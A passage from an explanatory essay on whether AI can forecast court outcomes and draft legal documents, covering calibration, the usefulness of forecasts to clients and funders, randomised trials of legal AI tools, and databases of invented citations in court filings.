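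Blue J's developers have made claims of this second kind. According to an article in Tax Notes, a user can get "an accurate estimate of the relevance of each factor" by changing the U.S. tax authority's 20 factors one at a time and watching the forecast move. Alarie demonstrates the method on *Ramirez v. Commissioner*. Juan Ramirez, a radio host in San Antonio, had found sponsors himself and earned $82,000 promoting their products, and the U.S. Tax Court treated him as a contractor for that work. The program also classified him as a contractor, with 95% confidence. Alarie then changed the facts so that the network, Univision, decided when and where Ramirez met sponsors and required weekly reports. Its confidence in that answer fell to 66%. When he also had Univision choose the sponsors, the program classified Ramirez as an employee, with 68% confidence.

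The first change lowers the odds of a contractor result from 19 to 1 down to about 2 to 1, and the second lowers them to about 1 to 2. These effects are large, and there is more reason to think they are causal than in the bad-faith example, because control over the work is part of the test judges say they apply. But firms that dictate a worker's schedule usually direct the work in other ways too. If the questionnaire leaves some of these out, the program counts their effect as part of the schedule's. A firm that gives up only its control of the schedule would then gain less than the forecast suggests.

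The figures are also more useful to some clients than to others. York University's report mentions that users could consult the program before they act and arrange their affairs to get the result they want. A firm drafting next year's contracts can do that, but by the time Ramirez was in court, his dealings with the sponsors were over, and his lawyer could change only which evidence and arguments to present.

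This kind of testing does not work with text classifiers. In the 2016 European study, the "Sentencing" topic had the most negative weight for Article 3. A prisoner's lawyer could raise the score by cutting every mention of the sentence from the text, without strengthening the claim.

### Who holds which information, and when

According to Medvedeva and McBride, to build a useful system, developers should first identify who will use it, for what, and at which point in the proceedings. They should then test it on the documents the user will have at that point. After that, they should work out what sort of explanation the user needs and what harm a wrong answer could do.

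Most published accuracy figures for the European Court of Human Rights fail the test. Someone deciding whether to apply has her own account of events and the judgments of her national courts, normally in her own language, so a program for her would have to handle many languages or serve a single country. If the Court communicates the case, she also has its summary and questions, and about twelve weeks to consider a settlement. The 65 to 68% accuracy measured in 2021 is for forecasts made at this stage. Later, a law firm could use its written submissions, but the developers would have to test the program on earlier submissions and their results.

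A government knows its own file and has the experience of every earlier case against it, while most applicants come to Strasbourg once. Engstrom and Gelbach expect tools that predict outcomes to change how costs and information are distributed between the parties to a lawsuit. If both sides had the same reliable forecast, their estimates of the outcome would move closer together and more cases would settle. If only the government had one, it could offer small sums to applicants who did not know their cases were strong.

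The tax predictor has a clear user, a tax adviser, and a clear purpose, but its developers tested it on facts that judges had found. This is a serious gap for a dispute already in court. It matters less for a firm planning a contract, because the firm chooses many of the facts itself and nobody contests them yet. The predictor may therefore suit planning better than litigation.

One possible objection to Medvedeva and McBride's standard is that it would stop most research, because courts seldom publish what the parties file. They partly allow for this by applying the standard only to test data, not training data. A law firm could also run such a test privately on its own closed files.

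### Whether 70% means 70%

A client can use a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that clients who hear "70%" win about 70% of the time. Calibration is different from accuracy, and a useful forecaster must also distinguish strong cases from weak ones. If 60 of every 100 tenants win, a program that tells every tenant "60%" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help any of them decide.

Blue J's developers calibrate their system and attach a percentage to every prediction, according to Bloomberg BNA. They have also published forecasts of pending cases. In *Unbridled Losses*, Alarie, Condon and Rahman (2023) recall giving an 81% chance that an appeals court would uphold the Tax Court's ruling in *Skolnick*, a dispute over whether a horse-breeding and racing business aimed to make a profit. The court upheld the ruling, and they call this a demonstration of predictive power. But U.S. appeals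 courts uphold most of the rulings they review, so always predicting that outcome would have given the same answer. One case also can't test the 81% figure, because a single success would still be likely if such forecasts came true only 60% of the time.

A researcher needs about 320 cases with a forecast of 70% to check, to within five percentage points, whether such forecasts come true 70% of the time. Few law firms have that many cases of one kind, and by the time a firm does, some will be old enough that the law may have changed since.

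Balanced training data also miscalibrate a program's probabilities. Suppose a program trained on equal numbers of violations and non-violations gives a European case a 70% chance of a violation. Among the Court's 2014 judgments, 85% of which found a violation, the corrected chance is 93%. Among all the applications the Court disposed of that year, it is about 6%, even assuming every judgment found a violation. The client therefore needs to know which of these groups her case is in.

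Some evidence from 2026 is encouraging. In the study of civil cases from twelve U.S. states, the most confident forecasts were right 95 to 97% of the time, which is what good calibration would look like at that end of the scale. With an overall accuracy of 61%, though, a large share of litigants must have received much less certain forecasts. Stiglitz's forecasts of the justices' votes, which were off by about six percentage points on average, show how much such an error matters. The average squared error of a set of forecasts splits roughly into three parts:

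squared error ≈ miscalibration + p(1 − p) − separation

Here p is the overall rate of the outcome. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the outcome occurred in the cases given that forecast. Separation measures how far those frequencies spread around p. Stiglitz's error was 0.17, and p(1 − p) was 0.23. If every forecast was six points off, miscalibration was about 0.004, which leaves about 0.06 for separation. Perfect calibration would hardly have reduced the error, most of which arose because the model could not predict which way many of the votes would go.

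There is less recent evidence about trained people. Doctoral students in the study by Watson and colleagues did worse than the best simple classifier, but the comparison tested only which result they picked, so it does not show whether their confidence was justified. It also used summaries of judgments, whereas a practising lawyer could have questioned a client.

### One case and the long run

Floris Bex and Henry Prakken, two researchers on AI and law in the Netherlands, conclude in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (2021) that even a well-calibrated program helps a judge with an individual case only if it gives legal justifications, and that the judge should then consider only those justifications.

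Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, use an example about names to show why a program's success rate may not apply to a particular case. Suppose 80% of people with an Italian first name are Italian. If all we know about a man is that he is called Giovanni, we can reasonably put the chance that he is Italian at 80%. If we then learn that his surname is Dutch, that figure no longer applies to him. A program's success rate likewise describes a class of cases, and a judge always knows more about the case in front of her than its predicted outcome.

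Bex and Prakken then consider the reply that following the program might still produce fewer mistakes overall. A bank that grants loans cares about its losses over thousands of customers, so it can sensibly rely on statistics and ignore what is special about one of them, but the customer wants the bank to look at her own situation. Bex and Prakken think that courts, like the customer, mostly care about the individual case. If a legal system aimed instead at the fewest errors in the long run, and a program provably achieved that, they see no principled reason against relying on it.

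Only half of this reasoning about judges applies to lawyers. A judge owes each party a decision based on her own facts, but a client asking about her chances wants the most accurate estimate available, and giving her a statistical one is not unjust if it proves to be the best. The half that does apply is that a lawyer, like a judge, knows things the program does not.

But a lawyer with extra knowledge can adjust a forecast instead of discarding it. Suppose that 1 in 100 Italians called Giovanni has a Dutch surname, compared with 1 in 2 of the other Giovannis. The odds that a Giovanni is Italian start at 4 to 1, and a Dutch surname divides them by 50, so the chance drops from 80% to about 7%. Similarly, a lawyer can lower a forecast when a key witness has withdrawn. She should adjust only for facts that the program has not already used, and with a text classifier she may be unable to tell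 which these are. Her own experience also comes from other people's cases, so it has the same weakness that Bex and Prakken find in the program.

A test comparing the accuracy of adjusted and unadjusted forecasts would settle whether lawyers should adjust them. In the 2002 contest, the experts could consult any source but predicted Supreme Court cases less accurately than a model using six coded facts about each case, so people's adjustments may sometimes make forecasts worse.

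### Reasons grounded in law

An explanation lets the user check a forecast against what she knows. The prisoner who applied to Strasbourg a month late would get no warning from a program that replies "violation, 90%". If the program also gave the small size of his cell as its reason, a lawyer would notice that this has nothing to do with the deadline. Medvedeva and McBride therefore consider reasons grounded in law essential for people without a lawyer, and for any system that replaces a judge. They consider such reasons desirable but not essential for lawyers, because lawyers should work out their own explanations.

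A 2023 paper set three conditions for a useful explanation of a forecast: it must rest on law, concern a future judgment, and have been tested for sound reasoning. The paper identified no system that met all three. Programs that highlight influential words don't meet the first condition. Language models that write out legal reasoning look better, but their text may not reflect how they reached the prediction.

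Bex and Prakken reject text classifiers like the 2016 one as tools for judges, because nobody can tell whether the prediction rests on legal grounds. They see more promise in programs that use legally meaningful factors, as the tax predictor does, but say that showing similar cases is not yet a legal explanation. Programs that apply a model of legal reasoning can give a legal explanation. Experts would still have to rate its quality, as doctors once rated the advice of the medical program MYCIN, and experiments would have to show that people decide better with it. Dutch researchers ran such studies in the 1980s and 1990s with civil servants who decided on social benefits, but Bex and Prakken find them rare now.

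For a tax adviser, the similar cases may be the most valuable part of a forecast. She can read them, see whether her client's situation differs, and cite them in a letter. She is then using the forecast to find relevant cases, so a wrong percentage does less harm.

Explanations matter more when a forecast has legal effect. Davidov (2024), in *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem*, proposes that a prediction should set a worker's default legal status until a court rules otherwise. A worker wrongly classified as a contractor now has to sue, and few do. The proposal would shift the burden of suing to the employer. It would also turn the forecast from advice that a client may ignore into a decision that someone will want to contest, and a percentage alone gives them no reasoning to challenge.

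### Decisions that need only a number

A client can sometimes decide whether to settle from a forecast alone, without knowing the reasons behind it. Suppose a supplier claims €40,000, the case would cost her €8,000 whether she wins or loses, and the other side offers €20,000. Going to court is worth 40,000p − 8,000 to her on average, where p is her chance of winning, and this exceeds the offer only if p is above 70%. If the forecast is 45%, accepting the offer is better on average even if the forecast is ten points too low. If it is 68%, an error of that size could change the answer, so she should spend money on better information or decide according to her attitude to risk.

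Medvedeva and McBride suggest that forecasts based on the Court's summaries of communicated cases could help with settlement decisions, since an applicant with poor prospects might prefer to avoid years of proceedings. But a plaintiff deciding whether to settle needs to know her chance of winning if she refuses. The system for U.S. civil cases predicts whether the plaintiff will win, lose or settle, which is of little help to her because settling is her own choice. Past results may also overstate her chance of winning, because the plaintiffs who refused to settle may have had unusually strong cases.

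Litigation funders pay a claimant's costs in return for a share of the proceeds if she wins. Like the bank in Bex and Prakken's comparison, they hold many cases and care about the total. Suppose a funder pays €50,000 towards each of 100 cases and receives €150,000 for each win. It breaks even if a third of them succeed. With a true win rate of 40%, it can expect a profit of €1 million, and the chance of a loss is about 9%. If the forecast win rate is 40% but the true rate is 34%, the expected profit falls by nine tenths to €100,000, although a six-point error would rarely change one client's decision. Funders also pick the cases with the highest forecasts, which are more likely than the rest to be overestimates.

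Forecasts can also help clients budget. Katz describes how a firm used more than $15 billion of legal spending data to show companies what law firms actually charge. An employer facing 200 similar claims of €10,000 each, with a 30% chance of losing each one, can set aside €600,000. If the claims are independent, the final bill will probably be within about €130,000 of that. But if a higher court changes the rule on which all 200 depend, they will all have the same outcome, and the employer could owe €2 million.

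## From forecasting outcomes to drafting legal documents

A client who turns down a settlement needs legal documents as well as a probability, and neither the 2016 nor the 2017 system can write them. Each outputs only a label, such as "violation" or "reverse". Nobody can reconstruct a document from that label, because countless texts, most of them nonsense, would fit it.

Suppose the courier who says that a delivery firm set her hours takes the firm to court. Her lawyer's brief must cite real decisions that courts still follow and that support its points. It must also fit her instructions, which may be to keep her job even at the cost of some back pay. If the firm then rewrites its contracts, its lawyer must provide for events that have not happened, such as a courier falling ill or a competitor buying the firm. Most contracts never reach a court, so there is usually no verdict to show whether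 the lawyer drafted well.

### How lawyers spend their hours

Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, worked out how much of their time lawyers spend on such writing. They used invoices that law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015, worth $2.31 billion in 2014 alone. Lawyers had marked each entry with one of 114 task codes, which Remus and Levy grouped into 13 categories. They put document drafting and legal writing in separate categories. Document drafting covers contracts, wills and other papers that record what people have agreed or want, while legal writing describes the law or applies it to facts, as a brief does. Remus and Levy also estimated how far the software of the time would cut the hours in each category.

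| Task | Share of hours, firms with over 1,000 lawyers | Share of hours, smaller firms | Estimated cut in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | 27.0% | 19% |
| Court appearances and preparation | 13.9% | 14.5% | 5% |
| Legal writing | 11.4% | 17.7% | 5% |
| Advising clients | 9.3% | 3.2% | 5% |
| Document drafting | 5.0% | 4.0% | 19% |
| Document review for litigation | 4.1% | 3.6% | 85% |

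Remus and Levy count predicting outcomes as part of analysis and strategy, along with the rest of case planning, so forecasting takes an unknown part of that 28.5%. The two kinds of writing together take 16% of hours in the largest firms and 22% in the others. These shares are rough because the invoices leave out lawyers who practise alone, about 40% of the profession, and because lawyers have some freedom in choosing codes. One interviewee said that clients dislike paying for legal research, so firms move those hours to other categories.

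Remus and Levy thought that software could already predict judges' decisions more accurately than people in many cases, but they expected legal writing to be hard to automate. Enthusiasts had pointed to programs that wrote newspaper reports of baseball games. Those programs work from a record of every pitch and fit the players' names into ready-made phrases. Someone writing a brief has no such record, because the facts determine which law applies and the law determines which facts matter. The same precedent can also support opposite positions, so the writer has to argue for one reading of it. Contracts seemed easier to automate, since lawyers had used templates for them for decades. Across all categories of work, Remus and Levy estimated a 13% fall in lawyers' hours.

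Language models now write whole briefs, so this estimate is out of date on briefs. The difficulty that Remus and Levy described has moved from writing a brief to judging it.

### Checking a forecast and checking a draft

Anyone can mark a forecast once the court has ruled, and a program can mark 28,000 of them without a lawyer's help. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, by Sayash Kapoor, Peter Henderson and Arvind Narayanan, compares legal tasks on two scales: how clear the right answer is, and how much of the relevant information is available to the program. Sorting requests for legal help by area of law scores high on both. A forecast has a clear answer in the end, but it is hard to get right because the program cannot have all the information that will influence the judge. A court filing has no single right answer, because reasonable lawyers would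 choose different strategies, so it is hard to mark even when a program produces it in seconds.

Kapoor and colleagues add that the tasks that would change the legal profession most are also the hardest to evaluate, and so the most open to exaggerated claims. Their example is OpenAI's announcement that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice. The exam gives too much weight to knowledge of legal subjects, which language models are good at, and too little to practical skills. It therefore lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what people take it to measure. A forecasting score offered as evidence of drafting skill has the same defect.

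Some features of a draft have right answers. The U.S. Social Security Administration uses a simple program to find mistakes in its benefits decisions, such as a refusal that overlooks one of the applicant's medical claims. The program needs only the claim and the decision. The Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation that publishes U.S. court records, describes how far such checks go for documents written with AI. The table is based on Hicks (2026), *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

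| Mistake | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | A search in a database of citations |
| The case exists but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with each decision |
| The argument concedes too much or leaves out a strong point | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

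The first check takes little effort because the Free Law Project's tool can compare a citation with more than 18 million others. The last check depends on judgment, and two good lawyers may disagree. One might advise the courier to concede that she owned her van, to look reasonable, while the other might contest the point because ownership of tools counts under the legal test.

One invented case can also discredit a whole brief, whereas a wrong forecast leaves a program's other forecasts intact. Forecasting with 98% accuracy would be extraordinary, but if a program gets 98% of its citations right and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a brief with 30 citations contains no wrong one is 0.98³⁰, or 55%. For 95% of such briefs to have no wrong citations, the program would need to get 99.8% of citations right.

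*The Law and NLP* (2023), a review of research on language processing for law, found that judgment prediction was the most common task in the field and listed it among applications that fail to help practising lawyers. Researchers may have studied forecasting so much because they can easily check forecasts against published judgments, whereas nobody publishes thousands of graded briefs.

### Choosing words that a classifier likes

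A lawyer might still hope to use a forecasting program to help with drafting. She could enter her draft, change some words, and keep the version with the highest predicted chance of winning.

The 2016 classifier ignores the word "not", so a lawyer could reverse many of the allegations in her draft without changing the forecast.

Pasquale and Cashwell object to the whole approach, which they call a "jurisprudence of behaviorism" after the school of psychology that studied behaviour as a response to stimuli. They compare it to predicting a storm's path from the records of 10,000 earlier storms without understanding the atmosphere. They argue that the method treats a judge as something that turns briefs into rulings and replaces persuasion with prediction, whereas legal argument depends on meaning, with lawyers offering reasons that the judge can examine and the other side can answer. They therefore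 doubt that it is ethical for lawyers to choose words because a program has linked them with past wins, if the words are meant to influence the judge without her noticing. They want lawyers who use such tools during a case to tell the judge and the other side. They also want all parties to have equal access to tools that strongly influence advocacy, since richer litigants can otherwise buy an advantage.

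Lawyers have always chosen words for their effect, and it is generally accepted that they may learn, for example, that a certain judge prefers short briefs. Pasquale and Cashwell fear something different, which is influence that cannot be detected. If a program shows that successful complaints about prison cells usually give the floor area, a lawyer who adds the measurement is openly giving the judge a better reason to rule for her client.

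Hidden influence of this kind also requires that the words affect the ruling, which a classifier's correlations cannot show. The words in the European study were not the applicants' own, so their weights are not evidence that an applicant's wording influences judges. If every applicant adopted the phrases associated with winning, those phrases would soon be as common in losing cases and would no longer predict the outcome.

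Kapoor and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which a well-tested program points out features of briefs associated with bad outcomes, such as common errors, and the lawyer is free to ignore it. That would be useful even if the program's forecasts were mediocre, because errors are worth correcting anyway.

### How one model can do both tasks

Unlike the earlier systems, a language model can forecast and write by the same method. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every next word or part of a word. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. To get a forecast, a researcher can give it the filings in a case followed by "The Court will" and compare the probabilities of two continuations. If "reverse" has a probability of 0.3 and "affirm" 0.2, the model's estimated chance of a reversal is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

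A forecast only has to estimate what is likely, but a citation has to be accurate. A model trained on many citations can easily produce a plausible one, with two parties, a volume and a page number, for a case that never existed. Some legal products reduce this problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program first searches a legal database and then gives the model the documents it found, though the model can still misinterpret them.

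### Controlled trials with law students

The best evidence about drafting with AI comes from randomised trials, mostly of law students, in which chance decides who may use a tool. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes the first such trial, in which graders marked the work without knowing who had used GPT-4. The model made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

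Newer tools did better. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave upper-level law students either no AI, Vincent AI, a legal research product with retrieval, or o1-preview, which OpenAI built to work through a problem before answering. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports the details from the first version of the paper. The 127 students, from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, each completed six assignments. Barry (2024), in *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, describes these as the usual work of a junior lawyer.

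| Measure | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments with better work | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gain in quality on those assignments | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Invented items in all the work | 11 | 3 |

The gains came mainly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three assignments. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, except that o1-preview improved accuracy when students analysed a single document, a complaint the researchers supplied. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many invented items as work done without AI.

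The tools did not improve the one contract in the trial, a non-disclosure agreement. Of the assignments, it is the closest to what Remus and Levy call document drafting, which they had expected computers to help with more. One assignment is a small sample, and o1-preview dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do with contracts. But it shows that a tool can help people write persuasive letters without helping them write an agreement.

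Schwarcz and colleagues also report that the tools raised productivity by 50 to 130% on five of the six tasks, while the earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported 34 to 140% for o1-preview. The 140% is hard to reconcile with the other figures for o1-preview, because even its largest time saving and largest quality gain, combined in one assignment, would have raised the quality produced per hour by only 78%. The separate figures for time and quality are safer to quote. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, and the companies behind the tools gave free access.

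In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 students worked through a chain of tasks on an unfamiliar subject, legal restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's post whose writer had commented on a draft of the study, describes the design:

1. In up to 75 minutes, students combined five sources into a memo on the legal rule. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other used no AI.
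2. Both groups answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or notes.
3. Both groups had up to an hour to apply the rule to a client's problem, again without AI.
4. Both groups spent 20 minutes revising that second memo with Gemini.

According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the group with AI wrote first memos that were 50 to 70% better and finished sooner. Its members also did better on the client's problem, which everyone worked on without AI, although the researchers had expected early use of AI to weaken their understanding. When students revised their memos in the final step, those with weak memos often improved them, while some with strong memos made theirs worse. The quality of a document written with AI therefore depends partly on the person using it, so a single score for the model cannot measure it. The revision was hurried, and a lawyer with a day to check the changes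 might have kept only the good ones.

### Grading what models write by themselves

Other researchers have asked experts to grade text the model wrote without a human user. Stanford (2026) reported a study in which law professors wrote 40 contract law questions of the kind students ask after class. The professors answered the questions themselves, then graded answers without knowing whether a colleague or an AI system had written them. The AI systems did about as well as the best of the professors.

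Blind comparison works even when a question has no single right answer, because graders can prefer one text to another without agreeing on an ideal answer. The professors' own answers served as a baseline, as "always reverse" does for forecasts of the Supreme Court. The result is strong evidence that models can explain contract law and apply it to new situations. But the study did not test the parts of a brief that depend on an opponent, a client's instructions or a file of evidence, because a student's question comes with none of these.

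Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, has tested briefs more directly, using real U.S. case law and federal court records. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes gave up points their client did not need to concede, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. The cases were real and the text looked like ordinary legal writing, so checking for invented citations would not have caught these errors. Hicks does not report how often they occurred.

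### Invented citations in court filings

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing an unchecked brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Since April 2025 Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has collected such incidents in a public database. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involved people without a lawyer, but Hicks counts more than 800, roughly a third, that involved licensed lawyers.

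The numbers fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 cases after 54 days, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. The most recent figures will probably rise, because a judge first has to notice the problem and write about it, and Charlotin then has to find the decision. Meanwhile, in a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they had used AI at work, up from 80% a year before. If filings with invented cases fell while more lawyers were using AI, the risk per filing has probably fallen faster than the counts.

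Nobody knows that risk, though, because the database has no count of all the filings that people wrote with AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* also misses many invented citations because it includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The 2,334 cases are therefore a minimum, and Charlotin considers the number small, "all things considered". A separate list by a UK barrister, Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 cases on 28 October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so the two counts are not comparable.

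Even if AI tools invented fewer cases, their drafts could still be unreliable. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained that the other side's brief contained made-up quotations and legal rules. The lawyer who filed it admitted revising it with an AI tool without checking the citations, and filed a correction the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Checking such a brief against a citation database would not reveal the errors, because the cases exist.

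### Does skill at forecasting carry over?

Forecasting and drafting are arguably linked. Vern Walker, a law professor whom Remus and Levy interviewed, said that lawyers do legal research to find past arguments, estimate how likely similar ones are to succeed, and create new ones. On this view, a lawyer forecasts constantly while writing, guessing which argument the judge will find strongest, which objection will worry him and which point she can safely concede. Some of the faults in Harvey's test, such as needless concessions and missing arguments, look like bad forecasts. Both tasks also require understanding what the facts mean in law, and a language model draws on the same legal text for each. Stiglitz's model, which learned from briefs and transcripts of oral argument, forecast the Supreme Court's 2024 term better than the models that used only coded variables, so it probably learned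 something from the lawyers' arguments.

But a program can forecast well without any of this knowledge. In the 2002 contest, a model given six facts about each case beat a panel made up mostly of law professors, though it could not have written any part of a brief. Stillwell and Harrington found that much of the language models' success with individual votes came from the justices' usual political alignment. A model that had learned only that alignment would score well on votes without having learned any law. Accurate forecasts in cases where the justices depart from their usual alignment would be better evidence of legal understanding, because the alignment would not predict those votes.

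In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, the same tools improved letters but not the non-disclosure agreement. This suggests that skill does not carry over reliably even between kinds of legal writing, and it is unlikely to carry over more reliably from forecasting court decisions to drafting contracts.

Researchers could measure the link between forecasting and drafting by having the same models forecast pending cases and write briefs in them, with lawyers grading the briefs blind. Stiglitz and Stillwell and Harrington scored forecasts, while Schwarcz and colleagues, the Minnesota team and the Stanford professors scored written work. None of them scored the same models on both, though someone else may have.

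Such a study would need many models. With only ten, a correlation of 0.6 between the two scores would have a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.89, which includes both no link and a very close one. Newer and larger models also tend to be better at most things, so the two scores could rise together even if forecasting skill didn't improve drafting. A cleaner test would be to train a copy of one model on past cases and votes, as Stiglitz did with Llama 3.1, and compare its briefs with the original model's. If the copy forecast better but wrote no better, the gain in forecasting would not have carried over to drafting.
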